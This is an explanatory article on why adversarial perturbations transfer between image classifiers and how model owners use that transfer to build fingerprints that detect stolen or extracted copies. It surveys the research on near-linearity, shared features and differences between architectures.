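# Transfer of adversarial perturbations between models, and fingerprints built from them

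## What are adversarial perturbations, transfer and model fingerprints?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model answer wrongly. In a photograph, the change is often too faint to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported such perturbations for deep neural networks. It also reported that a perturbation computed against one network also fooled another network trained on a different part of the data. This carry-over between models is called transfer. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) recounts that edited e-mails fooled spam filters, which are simpler programs, as early as 2004, but that earlier work did not look for the smallest change that would work.

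Model fingerprinting uses transfer to check whether one model is a copy of another. A company may suspect that a competitor's online service runs on a copy of its model. The company can send the service perturbed inputs on which its own model gives unusual wrong answers. A copy should repeat those answers, while a model trained independently should not. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, so the definitions below do too.

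### Scores, margins and decision boundaries

An image classifier computes a score for every class it knows and answers with the class that scores highest. The raw scores go by the name of logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose a picture of a cat gets 5.1 for "cat", 4.6 for "dog" and −2 for "truck". The answer is "cat", and it wins by 0.5. That gap is the margin. For an input x and a class y, with s standing for the scores, it is

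g(x) = s_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of s_k(x)

The margin is positive where the classifier predicts y and negative where it predicts another class. It is zero on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches classes. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines this margin on logits. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the gap between the two highest probabilities, so margins from the two papers are on different scales.

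A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and a network's decision boundary is a surface in a space with that many dimensions. Two networks can classify nearly every ordinary photograph the same way and still have different boundaries, and perturbation-based fingerprints rely on these differences.

### How to compute a perturbation

Write f for the classifier, y for the correct class and δ for the change to the image. One way to pose the problem asks for the smallest change that alters the answer:

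minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

The other fixes a size limit ε and asks for the most damage within it:

maximise loss(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The loss is the number that training reduces, and it is large when the output is far from the correct answer. The bars denote size. Serban and colleagues list the usual ways to measure it: the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean distance, and the largest change to any single pixel.

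Three families of method find δ:

- A one-step attack works out, for each pixel, which direction raises the loss, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction.
- An iterative attack takes many smaller steps of the same sort and, after each one, trims the total change back to within ε.
- A minimal-distance attack goes after the smallest-change problem and stops at, or just past, the decision boundary.

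The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They used it to change the answer of GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong class. Goodfellow (2018) says in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that "adversarial example" has no standard definition, and prefers one that covers any input designed to cause a mistake, regardless of whether the change is small or the attack succeeds. The narrower sense, which requires a small change, is the useful one for fingerprints because it keeps the input near the boundary that the owner wants to probe.

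### Transfer rate and targeted transfer

The source model is the model used to compute a perturbation. The transfer rate to another model is the fraction of perturbed inputs fooling the source model that also fool the other model. For example, if 80 of 100 perturbed images fool the source model, and 20 of those 80 also fool another model, the transfer rate is 20/80, or 25%.

Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) give this formula under the name "fooling rate" in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, but their glossary describes the fooling rate as the share of images that the other model gets wrong, with no condition on the source model. Published figures differ in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues, for instance, compared two networks for handwritten digits, one of them hardened by training on perturbed images. Perturbations from the ordinary network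 gave the hardened one an error rate of 19.6%, while perturbations from the hardened network gave the ordinary one an error rate of 40.9%. These are error rates rather than transfer rates in the strict sense, but they show that transfer between two models can differ by direction.

Targeted transfer also requires the other model to give the same wrong answer as the source model. If the source model labels a perturbed cat image "dog" and another model labels it "frog", the perturbation has transferred, but the targeted transfer has failed. Fingerprints need targeted transfer because the owner compares a suspect model's answer with a recorded one. The owner does not have to choose the wrong class in advance. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, run an untargeted attack and record whatever wrong class their source model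 gives.

### Modified copies, extracted copies and the two meanings of "retrained"

Someone who steals a model's weights will probably alter them to save money or hide the theft. Pruning removes the weights or neurons that matter least. Quantization rounds each weight so it can be stored with fewer bits. Fine-tuning trains the model further, perhaps on new data. Each method produces a modified copy of the source model, usually with a slightly different decision boundary. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, fine-tuning has been the main test of durability for many fingerprinting methods.

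Distillation trains a new model, called an extracted copy, to imitate the outputs of an old one. It requires only those outputs, not the old model's weights, and the new model can have a different architecture. Yang and colleagues and Geng and colleagues classify distillation as "model modification". Lukas and colleagues treat extraction as a separate category, which seems better because a copy trained from scratch inherits no weights from its source, so a fingerprint has much less to detect.

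Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed inputs with their correct labels, so that perturbations fool it less often. In the version from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), an inner step searches for the perturbation within the size limit that raises the loss most, and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower that loss. A thief can apply adversarial training to stolen weights, or use it while training an extracted copy from scratch.

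"Retrained" is the word most likely to mislead a reader of these papers, because it has two meanings. It can mean training a fresh network for the same task on the true labels, perhaps even with the same images. This produces an independent model, since it is trained without using the source model. Lukas and colleagues use "retraining" to mean having the source model label the images and then training a fresh network on those labels, which produces an extracted copy.

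Extracting a copy of a model and training an independent one look almost identical from the outside. To build their fingerprint, Lukas and colleagues trained 18 networks of each kind, all with the same architecture (ResNet20) and all on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Only the labels differed, with the copies trained on the source model's labels and the independent models on the true ones. The source model was right on 89.3% of test images, so it mislabels roughly one in nine photographs that are new to it, and a network trained on its labels learns those mistakes too. A fingerprint should match the extracted copy but not the independent model, and it can distinguish them only by the traces of those labels. Lukas and colleagues also tested mixed cases, in which the thief had true labels for up to 80% of the data, and no definition settles at what point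 such a model stops being a copy.

The term "surrogate" is nearly as confusing. Lukas and colleagues use it for a stolen copy of a model, Gu and colleagues for the model on which an attacker computes perturbations, and Yang and colleagues for the stand-in models that an owner trains while designing a fingerprint.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

A watermark is a behaviour that an owner deliberately trains into a model so they can recognise it later. For example, an owner might teach a network to answer "aeroplane" whenever a certain sticker appears in the picture. Some watermarks are in the model's weights, and checking them requires access to the model's internals, which *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) calls white-box access. Black-box checking requires only the ability to query the model.

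Fingerprinting doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy as a watermark can. The owner searches the finished model for inputs that help identify it and stores them with the model's outputs. Lukas and colleagues describe this as a pair of algorithms. *Generate* takes the source model and its training data and returns a secret set of inputs with the source model's outputs. *Verify* takes a suspect model's outputs on the same inputs and returns yes or no. The owner needs full access to their own model but only query access to the suspect, and doesn't have to do anything before release.

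Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Queries, Representation & Detection* that fingerprints, unlike watermarks, come with no theoretical guarantee on the rate of false alarms. An owner who plants an arbitrary secret in a model can estimate how unlikely an unrelated model is to show it, but an oddity that arose in ordinary training may well arise in someone else's training too. The case for any fingerprint therefore has to rest on experiments with real copies and real independent models.

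Those experiments test whether a fingerprint still matches modified or extracted copies of a model (survival) and does not match independent models (uniqueness). Most papers call survival "robustness", which is confusing because elsewhere in this field a robust model is one that resists perturbations. Adversarial training makes a model more resistant to perturbations but can make its fingerprint less likely to survive.

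### One verification, with invented numbers

The scores in this example are made up. An owner has stored 100 perturbed images with the source model's answers, and sends the images to a suspect model. The share of answers that agree with the record is the matching rate:

matching rate = (number of inputs with suspect's answer = recorded answer) / (number of inputs)

The owner has set a threshold of 60 matches, so they flag a pruned copy with 93 matches but not an independent model with 20.

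Two more suspect models are harder to classify. A competitor's honestly trained model happens to match 64, so the owner wrongly flags it, which is a false accusation. An extracted copy matches only 52, so the owner doesn't flag it, which is a missed copy. Raising the threshold to 70 clears the competitor but still misses the copy, while lowering it to 50 catches the copy but still accuses the competitor. No threshold classifies both correctly, because the competitor's model scored higher than the copy.

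Lukas and colleagues chose their thresholds from measurements, with values from 63% to 87% depending on how large a perturbation they allowed. A threshold based on chance would be too low, because random guessing among ten classes would match about 10 inputs in 100, while independent models in their experiments matched more than 50% of one fingerprint. They suspect this is partly because almost any network tends to mistake a perturbed image of a cat for a dog.

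Because the result depends on the threshold, researchers also use AUC, which does not depend on a single threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen copy has a higher matching rate than a randomly chosen independent model. Suppose three copies match on 93, 81 and 52 inputs, and three independent models match on 64, 35 and 20. The copy has more matches in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every copy has a higher matching rate than every independent model. Yang and colleagues and Geng and colleagues both use AUC as their main measure, each with test sets of 120 copies and 120 independent models.

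A high AUC can overstate how useful a fingerprint is when false accusations must be rare. If one independent model in ten scores above every copy and the other nine score below every copy, the AUC is 0.90. But an owner willing to accuse at most 5% of independent models would have to set the threshold above every copy's score, and would catch none of them.

A stricter measure, TPR at 5% FPR (true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate), is the share of copies detected when the owner sets the threshold to accuse at most 5% of independent models. With 120 independent models, that allows six false accusations. If 90 of 120 copies reach the same threshold, the TPR is 75%. Godinot and colleagues report this measure because false accusations have serious consequences, and Geng and colleagues give results at 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% FPR. *FBI* (2022) reports a TPR at 5% FPR of 66.9% with 100 queries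 and 72.7% with 200 for IPGuard, an early scheme that uses inputs close to the decision boundary. Even 5% is a generous allowance, since an owner who checked 1,000 independent models could falsely accuse 50 of them.

### What a fingerprint asks of transfer

Yang and colleagues write the ideal as a pair of conditions. For a stored input x* with recorded answer y*,

P′(x*) = y* for every copy P′, and I(x*) ≠ y* for every independent model I

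In practice, only some copies give the recorded answer, and some independent models give it too. Lukas and colleagues therefore score each perturbation by multiplying the share of copies that give the recorded answer by the share of independent models that do not. If 90% of copies and 20% of independent models give that answer, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Perturbations may transfer better to copies of a model than to independent models. Goodfellow notes that transfer improves when an attacker trains a substitute to mimic the target's outputs, which is also how extracted copies are made. But independent models share perturbations with the source model too. A perturbation that drives every model to the same wrong answer, though valuable to an attacker, is useless as a fingerprint, so the owner needs perturbations that transfer to copies but not to independent models.

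## Why does a perturbation made for one model fool another?

A perturbation made for one model transfers to another when it moves an image across both models' decision boundaries. The geometry is exact for two linear classifiers, so they are the easiest case for seeing how the same perturbation can affect a copy and an independent model differently.

### Two linear classifiers

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to a constant. The sign of the total determines the class, so the decision boundary is flat. Moving an image directly against the weights lowers the total fastest, so the most efficient perturbation is a step of some length r in that direction.

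Suppose an owner computes this step on the source model, whose weights form the vector w₁, and tries it on another model with weights w₂. The step moves the image towards the other model's boundary by

r · cos θ, with cos θ = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. The perturbation fools the other model if r · cos θ is larger than the image's distance from that model's boundary.

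Here are some invented numbers, with the image at distance 1 from both boundaries:

| Other model | cos θ | Movement when r = 1.5 | Movement when r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.95 | 1.425 (fooled) | 2.375 (fooled) |
| Independent model | 0.5 | 0.75 (not fooled) | 1.25 (fooled) |

The copy changes its answer once the step length r exceeds 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and the independent model changes its answer once r exceeds 2. Any step between those lengths distinguishes the two models because it fools only the copy, while a longer step fools both.

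A cosine of 0.5 is surprisingly high for two models with unrelated weights. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√784, or 0.04. At that angle, the step would need a length of about 28 to fool the other model, which is the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one, so perturbations would practically never transfer. They can transfer because separately trained models have related weights. For example, Goodfellow shows two logistic regressions (linear classifiers that output a probability) whose weights look much alike, even though they were trained on different sets of handwritten 3s and 7s.

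### Gradient size, alignment and variability

A deep network has no single weight vector, but at any given image it has a gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel changes. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used gradients to extend the linear calculation to other models. Write ĝ for the source model's gradient at an image and g for the other model's. Within a Euclidean size limit ε, the best small step against the source model is ε · ĝ/‖ĝ‖. If the other model's loss is roughly linear over that step, it rises by

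Δloss ≈ ε · (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε · S · R

with S = ‖g‖ and R = (ĝ · g)/(‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

R is the alignment of the two gradients, and in the linear example its size is cos θ. S is the size of the other model's gradient, which doesn't depend on the source model. When the two gradients point the same way, R is 1 and the loss rises by ε · S, the largest rise that any perturbation of that size could cause under this approximation. The rise is half as large when R is 0.5.

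Demontis and colleagues add a quantity that does not appear in the product. They imagine training the source model many times, on different samples of the same kind of data, and measuring how much its loss at a fixed point varies:

V = E[loss²] − (E[loss])²

A high V means that the loss surface depends heavily on which images the model was trained on. An attack on such a model may climb a peak in the loss that other models don't have.

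Demontis and colleagues tested these quantities on models that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each source model on 5,900 digits and each target on a different 5,900, and repeated the experiment ten times. They used several kinds of linear model, support vector machines and small neural networks, each in a weakly and a strongly regularised version (regularisation is a penalty during training that keeps a model smooth). The strongly regularised models had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. They also made better source models on average, even with only a fifth of the training data. The alignment R correlated with how similar the perturbations from two models were, and with how well a transferred attack did compared with a direct one. Experiments on Android malware gave the same main findings.

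The formula is less general than it looks. S and V can only be compared between models of the same kind. For example, the weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest S of all but was not the most vulnerable model. The neural networks in the digit experiment were tiny, with two hidden layers of 50 units. The formula also does not cover every way a model can fail. Random forests, which vote over many decision trees and have no gradient, were easy to fool with other models' perturbations of digits. Demontis and colleagues inspected the trees and found one that decided between 8 and 9 by checking whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. This perturbation transferred because the tree was fragile, and the tree could hardly be said to resemble the source model.

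*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) compared how attacks transfer between separately trained versions of Inception, a large image classifier. One iterative attack fooled its source model in more than 99% of cases, while the one-step attack fooled the source least often. The paper suggests that methods which are better at fooling the source may transfer less. A plausible reason is that many small steps can follow fine details of the source model's loss that another model is unlikely to share.

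None of this explains why R should be high between models that two people trained separately.

### Near-linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks behave enough like linear classifiers for the geometry of the linear example to apply almost directly. Engineers build networks from units that are linear or nearly so, since those are easier to train. In high dimensions, linearity is enough to make a model vulnerable. If an attack moves each of n pixels by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by

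ε · m · n

where m is the average magnitude of a weight. Doubling the number of pixels doubles the change in the score, though no single pixel moves any further.

The one-step attack from the previous section comes out of this reasoning. For logistic regression it is exactly the worst perturbation of its size, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Applied to a deep "maxout" network, for which it is only an approximation, it still produced an error rate of 89.4% on all ten digits. (An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it on the ground that these digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them.)

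"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" suggests that all networks trained for a task resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the same data. Because that classifier is much the same whichever sample of the data it learns from, the networks also resemble each other. To test this, the paper computed perturbations on a deep maxout network and applied the perturbed images to two simpler models. One was a softmax classifier, which is linear, and the other was an RBF network, which is strongly nonlinear because its units respond only to inputs near a stored point. Among the perturbed images that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong digit for 54.6% and the RBF network for 16.0%, so the linear model shared more of the deep network's mistakes, as the hypothesis predicts.

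Another of their experiments is more worrying for fingerprints. They trained twelve maxout networks with different random seeds and combined their predictions. The group's error rate was 91.1% under perturbations computed against all twelve networks and 87.9% under perturbations computed against only one. The other eleven shared that network's architecture and training set but were trained separately, and they provided almost no protection.

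Many modern networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from an image to its perturbed version. The two ends lay in different regions, and borders were denser along the one-step attack's direction than along a random one. This is direct evidence against a literal reading of the linear account, in which an image and its perturbed version lie in the same linear region. The paper concludes that the result falsifies the linear explanation, which seems too strong. The network's output along the line can still be nearly linear if the slope barely changes from region to region, and counting the regions does not measure how much the slope changes.

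### Shared directions and close boundaries

In the linear example, a step need not go straight against the weights. It works in any direction close enough to that one. If the boundary is at distance d and the step has length r, the cosine between the step and the steepest direction only has to exceed d/r. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many such directions there are at right angles to one another. They proved that the largest possible number is

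k = 1/α², rounded down, where α = d/r

If a model's decision boundary is flat, the maximum number of mutually perpendicular directions in which a step of fixed length can reach it is the square of the ratio of step length to boundary distance, rounded down (or the number of dimensions, if that is smaller). With the boundary at distance 1, a step of length 2.5 allows 6 such directions and a step of length 5 allows 25. The more perpendicular directions work against each of two models, the more likely it is that some work against both.

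They then looked for these directions in two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with steps of length up to 5. An image had on average about 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the source model, and about 25 of them also fooled the other network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source model in 99% of cases and the other network in 89%. Two convolutional networks, the kind usually used for photographs, had much less overlap. About 15 directions fooled the source model, and only about 2 of them transferred.

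In the same paper, Tramèr and colleagues computed perturbations that never leave the flat region around the original image. These fooled the source model for 93% of test images but transferred only 17% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary one-step attack. This suggests that models share a broad trend in the loss but not its fine structure, such as its exact local slopes, though the confined perturbations may simply have ended up closer to the boundary.

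Next they measured how far apart the models' boundaries were. They moved from each test image in a straight line until the source model changed its answer, then measured how far along the same line another model changed its answer. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either. This held along the adversarial direction, along the line to the nearest image of another class, and along random lines. With an undefended neural network as the source, the boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64 away on average, and the gap to another undefended network's boundary was 0.32. Adversarial training of the other network widened the gap to 0.63. A step of length 5 goes far beyond both boundaries in either case, so it transfers easily. If a step only just crosses the source model's boundary, whether it transfers depends on the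 small gap between the boundaries, and fingerprints have to rely on such gaps to distinguish models.

Close decision boundaries explain transfer, but the closeness itself needs an explanation. Tramèr and colleagues looked for one in the data. They took the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7 and pushed each test image a distance of 4 along the difference between them, without using any model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one (which can also use products of pairs of pixels), and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%. The researchers also proved that any accurate quadratic classifier for this task must be vulnerable to that push, as accurate linear ones are, so the data alone guarantee transfer between such classifiers.

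They then built a case where transfer fails. They again trained a linear and a quadratic classifier on 3s and 7s, and perturbations of length 4 transferred between the two more than 60% of the time. Next, they altered two pixels in the middle of every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s, so that the sign of their product identified the digit perfectly. A quadratic classifier can compute that product, but a linear one cannot, so it ignores the two pixels. After training on the altered images, both classifiers were still easy to fool. The linear one was fooled by the usual smear across the digit, and the quadratic one by a change in the signs of the two pixels, but neither perturbation worked on the other model.

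Whether a perturbation made for one model fools another depends on which patterns the two models have learned to use. Two models can therefore be accurate on the same task and fragile on the same images without being fooled by the same perturbations.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made those patterns the whole explanation of transfer. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. Take two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and scale the feature so that its average is zero and its variance is one. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

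E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst perturbation δ that the size limit permits:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Some features are useful without being robust. For example, a faint texture might occur mostly in pictures of cats, but a tiny change to the pixels could erase or reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. Because these fragile features are in the data, separately trained networks tend to learn similar ones, and a perturbation that reverses them will fool all of those networks.

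The main experiment asks whether such features really exist in ordinary photographs. It goes like this:

1. Train an ordinary network (a ResNet-50) on CIFAR-10. It gets 95.3% of test images right.
2. Assign a new class to every training image. In one version the class is random. In the other it is always the next class on the list, so that every dog becomes a "frog".
3. Perturb each image, within a Euclidean size of 0.5, so that the network gives the new class. To a person the image looks the same as before.
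4. Store the perturbed image with the new class as its label. The collection now looks mislabelled.
5. Train a fresh network on this collection and nothing else.
6. Test the fresh network on ordinary, unperturbed images with their true labels.

One would expect the fresh network to be hopeless. Ilyas and colleagues found the following accuracies, on CIFAR-10 and on a version of the ImageNet photograph collection reduced to nine broad classes:

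| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% result is lower than the other but more impressive, because in the next-class version the visible content of a training image perfectly predicts its label. A network that learned from that content would call every test dog a frog, yet the fresh network made that kind of error on only 16.2% of test images. The perturbations must have taught it features that networks use to recognize real frogs.

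A control by Ilyas and colleagues supports this. They repeated the next-class version with an adversarially trained network in steps 1 and 3, and the fresh network gave the true class for 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%. An adversarially trained network usually gives the same answer when an attack perturbs the image, so the perturbations contained few fragile features of the new class. The fresh network learned from the visible content instead.

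To study transfer, they trained five architectures on the next-class collection. The architectures that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations when they were trained in the ordinary way. The pattern held for targeted transfer too. Five architectures is a small sample, and some untested factor could make an architecture score high on both measures. Still, this is the closest thing in this early work to a direct test of why particular pairs of models share perturbations.

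*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) raised the more specific doubt that the perturbations might carry faint traces of visible features, and that the fresh network could have learned from those. Goh found that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the network's 88% accuracy in the random-label version. The objection is much weaker for the next-class version, where the visible features point to the wrong answer.

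It is less clear what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than statistical accidents of the dataset. If so, nearly every competent model should learn them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that they are useful in any deep sense, arguing that such features should also let a network learn good general representations of images, not just the labels of one task. This dispute matters less for fingerprinting, because two models can share a feature that is useful for only one task.

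### Perturbations that do not transfer

A perturbation that plants a fragile feature from the data has some tendency to transfer, but not all perturbations work this way. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs perturbations that fool the model they were made for but do not transfer, because they are quirks of that classifier and not properties of the data. Ilyas and colleagues report that a network trained on images with these perturbations also fails to learn a good classifier.

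Nakkiran's construction both limits and supports the feature account. It shows that fragile features cannot be the source of all adversarial perturbations, a point Ilyas and colleagues accept. But its perturbations do not fool other models, and a newly trained network learns nothing useful from them, as expected if shared features are what makes a perturbation transfer.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbed inputs that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which it describes as blind spots of one particular set of weights. It illustrates both kinds with a single network's decision boundary. Whether a model's perturbations transfer may therefore depend on how the attack searches, since it can find either kind.

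### Fooled, but into a different answer

The maxout experiment also shows how much rarer targeted transfer can be than transfer to any wrong answer. If one counts only the perturbations that fooled both models, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Combining these with the earlier figures gives the full split:

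| Other model | Fooled at all | Same wrong digit, if fooled | Same wrong digit overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | about 65% | 84.6% | 54.6% |
| RBF network | about 29% | 54.3% | 16.0% |

Two models choosing uniformly at random among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time. Even the RBF network agreed with the maxout network far more often than that, but nearly half of its mistakes were different from the maxout network's.

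The feature account allows the same perturbation to cause different mistakes in two models, because models can learn the same features and weigh them differently. Suppose a perturbation of a cat picture adds 2 units of a "dog" feature and 1.5 units of a "frog" feature. A model that gives both features a weight of 1 gets totals of 2 and 1.5, and classifies the picture as a dog. A model that gives "dog" a weight of 0.5 and "frog" a weight of 1 gets totals of 1 and 1.5, and classifies it as a frog.

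When two models share features, a perturbation made for one will probably make the other wrong too, but we can predict which wrong answer the other gives only if it also weights those features similarly. This weighting may be more distinctive than the features, so a model owner looking for copies can require the same wrong answer to avoid some of the false matches that untargeted transfer would cause.

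### What to expect from copies and independent models

The explanations mostly agree that a perturbation should transfer to a modified copy. Pruning and fine-tuning start from the source model's own weights, so the gradients should stay well aligned at first. In the linear example, a thief could add a random change at right angles to the original weight vector and a third as long, and cos θ would still be about 0.95. A fingerprint could still fail in two ways. If further training makes the copy smoother, S falls, and a step that used to cross the boundary may stop short even though it points in the right direction. And if the fingerprint relies on blind spots of one set of weights, small changes to those weights might remove them.

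Fingerprints built from perturbations can also match independently trained models, which is a problem for an owner trying to identify copies. Near-linearity and shared features both imply that models for the same task will have partly aligned gradients, whoever trained them. In the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, perturbations transferred even though the source and target models shared no training images and the attacker never queried the target. The same conditions would hold for an innocent competitor's model. Because the task had only two classes, every perturbation that transferred would also have counted as a fingerprint match. Matches should be less common on tasks with many classes, on models that have learned different kinds of pattern (as with the altered 3s and 7s), and on smooth models with small gradients.

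The explanations differ most on extracted copies. An extracted copy starts from fresh weights, so it has no obvious way to inherit a flaw specific to the original model's weights, and a fingerprint built from such "bugs" should not match any extracted copy. A fingerprint built from features in the data should match extracted copies, but it should also match independent models for the same reason.

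The relabelling experiment suggests that some perturbations may fool a model and its extracted copies but not independently trained models. The fresh network in that experiment was a sort of extracted copy, because its labels were the original network's answers to the perturbed images. Those answers alone were enough to pass on many of the fragile features. A real thief would more likely query a model with ordinary photographs and learn much less about how it responds to perturbations. But perturbations specific to a model and its copies may still exist if some of the source model's unusual weighting of features comes through in its labels. Lukas and colleagues in effect search for them by picking fingerprints with a score that rewards agreement among copies and disagreement among independent models.

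## How does transfer change with architecture and training?

The transfer rate between two separately trained image models can range from a few percent to almost 100%, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). If an independent model has a rate near the top of that range, the source model's owner could falsely accuse its developer of copying. This is most likely when the two models share an architecture and training recipe. Published rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure them.

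### What goes into a transfer rate

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, attacked convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The networks had learned to classify ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For one pair, the source model was VGG-13 and the other model was DenseNet-121. No pixel could change by more than 15 on a scale from 0 to 255. The share of perturbed images that fooled DenseNet-121 depended on the attack:

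| Attack on VGG-13 | DenseNet-121 fooled |
|---|---|
| Five steps | 15.9% |
| One step | 19.1% |
| 100 small steps | 24.1% |
| Five steps with averaged gradients | 49.2% |

The networks and the size limit are the same in every row, yet the highest rate is three times the lowest.

Researchers also use different perturbation sizes. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured size as the root mean square change per pixel, and their attacks on single ImageNet networks averaged about 23 on the same 0–255 scale. Wu and colleagues let no pixel change by more than 15 in that experiment, so none of their perturbations could exceed 15 on this measure, well below that average.

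A third difference is which images the studies use to measure transfer. Liu and colleagues used 100 photographs that all their networks classified correctly. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, excluded only the images that the source model got wrong. The weakest of their 18 networks classified only 41.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, so some apparent transfer to it would be mistakes it makes even without the perturbation. They checked this by repeating the experiment on 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, and got consistent results.

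Papers differ in so many ways that a 60% transfer rate in one could easily reflect weaker transfer than a 30% rate in another, so comparisons within one study are much safer.

### Families of convolutional networks

The earliest large comparison suggested that architecture has little effect on transfer. Liu and colleagues tested three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Untargeted perturbations made on one network fooled the others 61% to 95% of the time, and those made on a ResNet did not consistently fool other ResNets more often than VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For example, perturbations made on ResNet-152 fooled ResNet-50 on 82% of images and GoogLeNet on 89%.

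Su and colleagues reached a different conclusion after testing all 306 source–target pairs of 18 networks from seven families. Perturbations from the VGG family transferred well to every other network, but most perturbations from other families transferred only within their own family. They suggest that an attacker could use this pattern to work out the architecture of a hidden model.

Wu and colleagues also found strong family effects. These are their rates for the five-step attack, with a limit of 15 per pixel:

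| Pair | First fools second | Second fools first |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 and VGG-16 | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 | 73.6% | 78.5% |
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 | 43.4% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| DenseNet-121 and VGG-13 | 58.7% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-101 and VGG-13 | 41.6% | 10.8% |

Perturbation size probably explains much of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues. Large perturbations, like the long step in the linear example, cross the boundaries of nearly all the networks, which hides the differences between families.

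Architecture family only roughly predicts transfer. Perturbations made on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-13 on 58.0% of images, more often than they fooled ResNet-101, a larger model from the same family.

VGG was an excellent source model for Su and colleagues and for Liu and colleagues, but a poor one for Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues used versions with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network, whereas Liu and colleagues used the original VGG-16. The difference in results could be due to batch normalisation or to the smaller perturbations Wu and colleagues used.

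The table also shows that transfer between two models can be much stronger in one direction than the other. Adversarial examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 more than three times as often as examples made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121. Wu and colleagues point out that similar decision boundaries cannot explain this difference, because similarity is the same in both directions. The approximation from Demontis and colleagues allows for it, at least roughly, because it also depends on the size of the target model's gradient.

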